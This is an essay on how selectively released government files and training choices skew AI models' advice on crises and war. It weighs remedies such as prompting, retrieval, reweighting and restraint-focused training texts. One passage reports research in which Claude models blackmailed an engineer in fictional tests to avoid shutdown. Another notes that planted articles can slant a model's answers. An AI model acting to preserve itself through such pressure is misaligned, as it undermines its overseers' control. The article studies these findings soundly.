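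The State Department's decision to publish chapters as agencies clear them is better than making readers wait for a whole volume. But it has a similar drawback, because the least troublesome chapters are likely to come out first. Readers now have the chapters on Canada, West Germany and the Nordic countries from a volume on Western Europe under Carter, and must wait for the other six.

Opening more files can make an estimate worse. Suppose a government carried out 100 covert operations and 40 succeeded. Scandals then force it to open the files on 50 of the 60 failures and 10 of the 40 successes. Counting the open cases would give a success rate of 17%. If the government had instead opened 20 files chosen at random, a third as many, the estimate would usually fall within 20 percentage points of the true 40%, and would be as likely to be too high as too low.

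Random release would be a poor way to satisfy the families of people who died in a particular attack, and they have a strong claim to see the files about that attack first. An agency that opened a famous set of files could also release a few hundred drawn at random from the same years, or at least publish a list of what it was still withholding.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

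Training a model on secret files would avoid the wait for declassification, but only for users with access to that model. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models in classified systems were already answering questions about secret documents. Training would also let them draw on documents that were not in the prompt.

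Under the reported plan, a company would place a copy of its model in a data centre approved for secret work, where it would be trained. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees with security clearances might see some of it in rare cases. The Pentagon planned first to test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The plan was still under discussion at the time.

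A model trained on secret files could repeat a secret to someone who should not have it. This could happen without any foreign spy, because even officers with a clearance may see only the information they need. A document search system can check each user's permissions before it opens a file, but a trained model has no comparable check because its weights blend what it learned from all the files.

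The Pentagon could train a separate model for each combination of permissions, but the number of combinations doubles with each restricted programme. Ten programmes would give 1,024, and few offices could afford that many models. Training a model to refuse improper questions would help, but even a small failure rate could cause regular leaks. If one answer in a million revealed a secret and staff asked 100,000 questions a day, there would be a leak about every ten days. Anyone who stole the model could also question it about the files for as long as they liked.

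Such training would also probably do little for strategic advice. The material that MIT Technology Review mentioned included surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, which could make a model better at recognising a missile launcher but contain little about why a negotiation succeeded. Papers on that subject are more likely to be in State Department and White House files.

Researchers could test the idea safely by training one small model on newspapers from the 1970s and another on the same newspapers plus State Department cables that the government has since released. They could then ask both models to advise on crises of the period. If the advice was much the same, there would be less reason to risk current secrets in the hope of better strategy.

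### Secret files have biases too

Officials write secret papers for a purpose, as they do public ones. Intelligence agencies collect most about the countries and weapons that worry their governments, so they write few reports about peaceful borders. War planners describe what an enemy could do, because their job is to prepare for it. A model trained mainly on such papers might overestimate threats. Panda and Reddie have a similar worry about models trained on books about nuclear strategy.

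Secret papers can also be wrong about the main point. The Pentagon study of November 1962 credited military threats with ending the Cuban missile crisis, because its writers did not know about Kennedy's private promise to remove the American missiles from Turkey. An officer who trusted the study because it was secret would have been worse informed than a sceptical reader of Khrushchev's memoirs twelve years later. Historians found the mistake because both governments opened files, but they could not correct a similar one in a corpus that stayed secret. The few people allowed to inspect that corpus might share its writers' assumptions.

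American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion shows how secret files can mislead. Intelligence agencies judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, which he did not. The presidential commission that investigated the failure reported in 2005 that the president's daily briefings had been more alarmist than the longer intelligence estimate, and that their headlines and repetition had given the impression of many separate reports when there were very few sources. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition sways language models in much the same way.

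## Can developers and users correct for the skew?

Governments decide which files to open, but developers and users can try to correct for the skew in what is already public. Users can reword a question in a minute, while developers can change the training corpus, which takes far longer but affects everyone who uses the model.

| Remedy | Who can use it | What it could correct | Evidence so far | Main cost |
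|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing instructions or settings | Any user | A model's failure to use what it knows | Less escalation in one wargame with a small model | Almost nothing |
| Retrieving archival documents | Archives, ministries, companies | Open documents that are rare in the corpus | Archives run such systems, but strategic advice is untested | Scanning and indexing |
| Reweighting sources | Developers | One side or language crowding out another | A related method works in economic history | Expert labour |
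| Labelling provenance | Developers | Official accounts that look like neutral ones | Indirect | Cataloguing huge numbers of pages |
| Adding texts on restraint | Developers | Too little writing about compromise and ending wars | Mixed results on other kinds of behaviour | Writing or generating the texts |

### Instructions and settings

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter tested the easiest remedy. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' wargame using Mistral-7B, a small open model with relatively little safety training.

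One change was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness there is in a model's choices. If an option has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to

p^(1/T)

A model that waits 60% of the time, threatens 30% and attacks 10% at a temperature of 1 would wait 78% of the time, threaten 20% and attack 2% at a temperature of 0.5. A real model applies temperature to each token, so the probabilities of whole actions would not change by exactly these amounts. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%, from 6.37 to 3.33.

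The other change was a reflection prompt, an instruction to write down private thoughts before acting. A prompt about ways to de-escalate lowered the average score by 57%, and one about balancing the country's objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary lowered it by 28%. The de-escalation prompt and the lowest temperature each reduced violent escalation by over 80%. Nuclear actions fell to zero with the de-escalation prompt, though there had been only about six across all ten original games.

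These effects are large for so little effort, but they come from ten games per condition with one small model. The temperature result may not carry over to other models, because a lower temperature only makes a model pick its most likely choice more often. If the model in the example had attacked 60% of the time, the same change would have raised that to 78%. Gemini's results in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark also showed that a model can be consistent without being cautious.

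Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a country that gave up something vital on the first day could have scored well.

They also tried adding a summary, under 50 words long, of research on escalation, which reduced the average score by only 8%. Asking the model to think about de-escalation reduced it much more, which fits the idea that models often fail to use information they already have. But the summary was about signalling and misunderstanding and didn't mention compromise or how to end a war, so this was a weak test of whether better reading material would help.

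### Retrieving documents from archives

A retrieval system can give a model much more than 50 words, and an archive can use such a system to answer questions about its own collection, with references. The European Parliament's archives and the National Library of Luxembourg already offer assistants that do this, and the US National Archives has piloted one called Archie AI.

Retrieval suits documents that are publicly available but have had little influence on what people write. Dobrynin's cable about the missiles in Turkey is only a few pages long, while a great many pages by other writers repeat the account given in *Thirteen Days*. Retrieval can put the whole cable in front of the model. It can also find documents that share a theme but no keywords, which helps a user who doesn't know the name of the relevant precedent.

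In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, Finn and Khosrowi object to how institutions present AI archive assistants. The European Parliament's website announced that its archives "now speak directly to citizens", and Archie AI described itself in a demonstration as an expert archivist. Users may then forget that officials wrote the documents for a purpose, that archivists chose which to keep, and that the assistant can search only the part that someone decided to scan. A historian would compare sources, explain why some deserve more trust, and look for evidence that the first search missed, whereas the assistant goes straight from a few documents to an answer.

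Selwyn Lloyd's minute from October 1956 leaves out the plan to attack Egypt. An assistant that could search only Lloyd's file might summarise and cite the minute accurately and still mislead the user. A historian might doubt that the French foreign minister had flown to London for the evening only to discuss the United Nations.

Finn and Khosrowi still value the assistants for finding documents, and they note that some answers warn of possible bias in the sources. They are less sure that general disclaimers work, because users often know too little to notice an error. A ministry could reduce the problem by having its system list the relevant documents, and the years and departments missing from the collection, before it answers. It should also remove retellings of the same account. Otherwise, five books based on *Thirteen Days* could outweigh the cable, because models give extra weight to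 repeated text.

### Giving scarce sources more weight

Developers can change the balance of a corpus without adding text by weighting each text's contribution during pretraining. If 98% of the text about a dispute came from one country and 2% from the other, giving the smaller share a weight of 49 would make their contributions equal.

It would also multiply every error in the smaller share by 49. The model might nearly memorize a few documents, and a single official newspaper could represent a whole country.

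For many languages there isn't much text to reweight. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes an attempt to build models from Polish texts published before 1918. One of the best-known existing collections, which covers 1830 to 1918, has about a million words. By a common rule of thumb, developers need 20 tokens for each parameter, so a million words would support a model of only about 100,000 parameters. The project gathered 3.1 billion words, which is still tiny compared with what is available in English.

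Choosing the right weights is harder than applying them. The earlier correction for recording rates works only if someone knows how many successes and failures went unrecorded. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, explain how to correct a different error, the mistakes that software makes when it reads historical sources. Experts check a random sample, measure how far the software is off, and subtract the difference:

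corrected average = software's average − average of (software's label − expert's label) in the sample

A version of the method was tested on the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. A program that guessed each person's gender from their name was right 81% of the time, but its guesses implied that women earned about 51% less than men, when the true figure was about 56%. Correcting the estimate with 326 randomly chosen records brought it to about 56%.

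A foreign ministry could use the same method on its old files. Suppose software labels 32% of 10,000 dispute files as ending in compromise. Historians then read 400 of the files, chosen at random, and find compromises in 44%, whereas the software had found them in 30%. The software's figure for the sample was 14 percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 32 + 14, or 46%.

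The sample has to be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities. If the historians checked only the famous disputes, they would be using the software's errors on well-documented cases to correct its results on obscure ones. Johansen and colleagues also limit the method to cases where an expert can check the answer in a source, so a ministry could use it to learn what its surviving files contain but could not recover the contents of files it had burned.

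### Labelling provenance

Eden's denial to the House of Commons and a historian's page about that denial are both just text to a training program. A developer could put a short label before each document giving its author, date and purpose, and the date it became public. The model would then learn which words tend to follow a particular kind of label:

p(text | label)

With enough examples, a model might learn that a government's statements during a secret operation often turn out to be false. That would help it assess new denials, which historians have not yet had a chance to correct.

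The evidence that developers can correct for the skew is indirect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) mentions several studies suggesting that low-quality or undesirable text can be useful in training if developers give it the right context. They can do this with control sequences, which are markers that indicate what kind of text comes next. None of this work appears to have involved historical documents.

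Labels could make the problem worse. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested favoured government bodies over other sources, so the label "official statement" might make a model more likely to treat a false denial as true. A developer could check this by training two small models on the same documents, one with labels and one without, and asking both about denials that later proved false.

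A good label is also hard to write. Robert Kennedy's name is on *Thirteen Days*, but Theodore Sorensen cut the passage about Turkey, so a label that named only Kennedy would leave out that cut, the most important fact about the book. Archivists keep an office's papers together because a memo may make little sense without the rest of its file. Training usually mixes documents from many sources, and a one-line label can't replace the file. Developers couldn't label every web page this carefully, but they could start with official papers, memoirs and state media.

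### Adding texts about restraint

Panda and Reddie want strategists to write more about de-escalation and ending wars, partly so that models can learn from it. Developers could also use another model to generate such texts. Either way, it matters whether the new texts change what a model does or only what it can recite.

The best evidence comes from tests of how AI systems behave when their own interests are at stake. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, including one where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations and had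 nothing to do with blackmail.

Training on examples of good behaviour worked better when the examples included the AI's reasoning. About 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of about 85 million tokens. The researchers matched that result with just 3 million tokens (roughly 22 books) of conversations in which the AI advised people about their own dilemmas. Training on these conversations also improved results on separate audits, while training on cases that resembled the tests did not.

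Kutasov and colleagues think that models fall back on what they learned in pretraining when their safety training doesn't cover a situation. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They didn't test this in wargames, but if the same thing happens there, a model whose post-training never covered a nuclear crisis might fall back on the Cold War literature.

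OpenAI found much less effect. Its researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs behaved well. They trained a second on documents in which the AIs behaved badly, and gave a third no extra documents. They then trained all three further in reasoning, without any safety training. The first model did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, as expected. But in more realistic conversations and tasks, the models trained on good and bad behaviour did not differ consistently. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad behaviour did better.

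The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so nobody can say which difference explains the conflicting results. The amount of text alone does not explain them, since OpenAI used over a hundred times as many tokens as Anthropic's advice set contained. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

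A model trained on books about ending wars might therefore pass an exam on the subject and still escalate in a war game. Anthropic's results suggest that the books should explain why a leader accepted a loss, not just report it. Developers should then test the model on crises unlike any in the books, such as a trade dispute or a naval accident.

### Models that stop at 1930

Knowing what a particular record teaches a model would help in choosing a remedy. Some researchers now train models only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie, the largest such model when it appeared, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They also trained a "modern twin" on today's web, using the same design and amount of computation.

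A researcher could use the pair to study how the Munich agreement of 1938 affects models' advice, by asking both to advise a government whose powerful neighbour demands a border region. The modern twin's corpus presumably includes many warnings about Munich, while Talkie's should include none. If the twin advised more firmness than Talkie, the writing about Munich would be one possible reason.

Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1930 would not work as well, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge, as Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments*. They set four conditions for drawing conclusions from a historical model. First, its corpus must support the claims researchers make about it. Second, no later information may enter the finished system. Third, the model, not the design of the experiment, must produce what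 participants see. Fourth, the comparison must isolate the cause, though they concede that every available modern model differs from a historical one in more than its cut-off date.

Talkie falls short of these conditions in several ways. It knows some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, because documents with wrong dates or modern introductions can get past the filters. It may therefore know something about Munich too. Scanning errors also limit what it learned. In controlled tests, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They also used a modern Claude model to judge Talkie's answers in post-training, so any caution in its advice might reflect the attitudes of 2026. Comparing the base models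 would make the Munich test better. Training two modern models on the same corpus, with every document about Munich removed for one of them, would be better still.

The historians Polay, Farr and Jack argue in *The Archive is Not a Toy* (July 2026) that the makers of the chatbot Talkie used printed English text because it was easy to get, a choice that favours white, male and elite writers. Much of the past never reached print, and most scanned handwriting has not yet been transcribed. Talkie nevertheless presents itself as a voice from 1930 and gives racist and sexist answers with no historical explanation. Five months before the release, Farr asked two of the developers about gaps in the corpus, and says they showed only vague interest.

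Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus is limited to English and call expanding it a high priority. The criticism applies most strongly to anyone who treats Talkie's answers as the opinions of people in 1930. Researchers could still use Talkie to study what printed English teaches a model, but they would need to know exactly what the corpus contains, and Polay and colleagues report that the team has not released its training data.

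Other historical models have similar limits. *TimeCapsule* (2026) used 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, most of them British. *Chronologic* (2026) explains that publishing practices and copyright law make English text from before 1931 unusually easy to obtain, so many of these models stop in the first third of the twentieth century. None of these models can show what the literature on nuclear strategy teaches, because it had not been written yet.

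### How a correction can do harm

Anyone who corrects a skew has to decide what is missing, and can create new gaps in the process. Suppose a developer adds a hundred essays to a model's training data that praise the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis as a model compromise. Unless some of them include Fidel Castro's view that Cuba had been a bargaining token, the model will learn to count a deal as successful when the great powers are satisfied. If the developer also adds generated stories in which restraint always works, the model may overestimate how often restraint succeeds, and the new text will hide the original gap.

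More restraint can also be bad advice. Fearon's work on deterrence suggests a cost that most wargames can't detect. Suppose a rival gains G if a government gives way to a challenge and loses L if it resists. The challenge is worthwhile if the chance of resistance is below

G / (G + L)

Suppose a rival gains 10 if the government gives way to a challenge and loses 30 if it resists. The challenge is then worth making only if the chance of resistance is below 25%. If an adviser's new caution lowers that chance from 40% to 20%, and the rival knows it, the challenge becomes worth making. The government may then handle each crisis more gently but face more of them. A wargame that starts after the challenge would capture the gentler handling but miss any increase in the number of crises.

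States could also exploit these corrections. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Llama 2 showed that a few thousand scripted articles added late in training can slant a model's answers. A developer who adds a small set of texts about restraint late in training is relying on the same sensitivity. A government could supply essays explaining why its neighbours should always compromise, or open only the files that make its own concessions look generous, and none of these texts would need to be false. If developers published a list of the added documents and their sponsors, outsiders could at least look for such influence.

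No weighting of the surviving records can recover what nobody wrote down or what officials destroyed. An instruction to consider missing evidence can make a model's advice less confident, but it can't supply what Eisenhower said about Lumumba in 1960.

### Asking for the missing cases

A user can still ask a model to look for gaps before it gives advice. Suppose an official's country has discovered that a rival is building a missile base nearby. Instead of asking how to respond, the official could write:

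> A rival power is building a missile base in a country near ours. Before recommending anything, list similar past disputes, including some that ended quietly. For each, state what both sides gave up, and name a source from each side. If a concession was secret, say when evidence of it became public. If you know of no source, say so. Then describe the kinds of cases probably missing from your list, and explain how they could change your recommendation.

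If the model brings up the Cuban missile crisis, the request for concessions on both sides should lead it to mention the missiles in Turkey. The request for dates should show how long the accepted explanation was wrong. A good answer would trace how the trade became public, from Khrushchev's claim in 1974 to the English publication of Dobrynin's cable in 1994. For a crisis from last year, the official would see that no secret papers are public yet and that the account relies on press reports and official statements.

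The official should check every source. Smith and colleagues found that little has been written on the subject, and models tend to fill a list even when there is little to draw on. The official could also ask the same question in a new conversation to see whether the model gives the same precedents.

The last part of the query can't produce the missing cases, but the official can work out how many would change the conclusion. Suppose the model finds ten disputes in which a government offered a compromise, and only three of the offers worked. If five quiet successes were missing from the list and no failures were, the true count would be eight out of 15, or 53%. An official who thinks five is plausible should ask the foreign ministry's archivists to look for such cases before ruling out a compromise.
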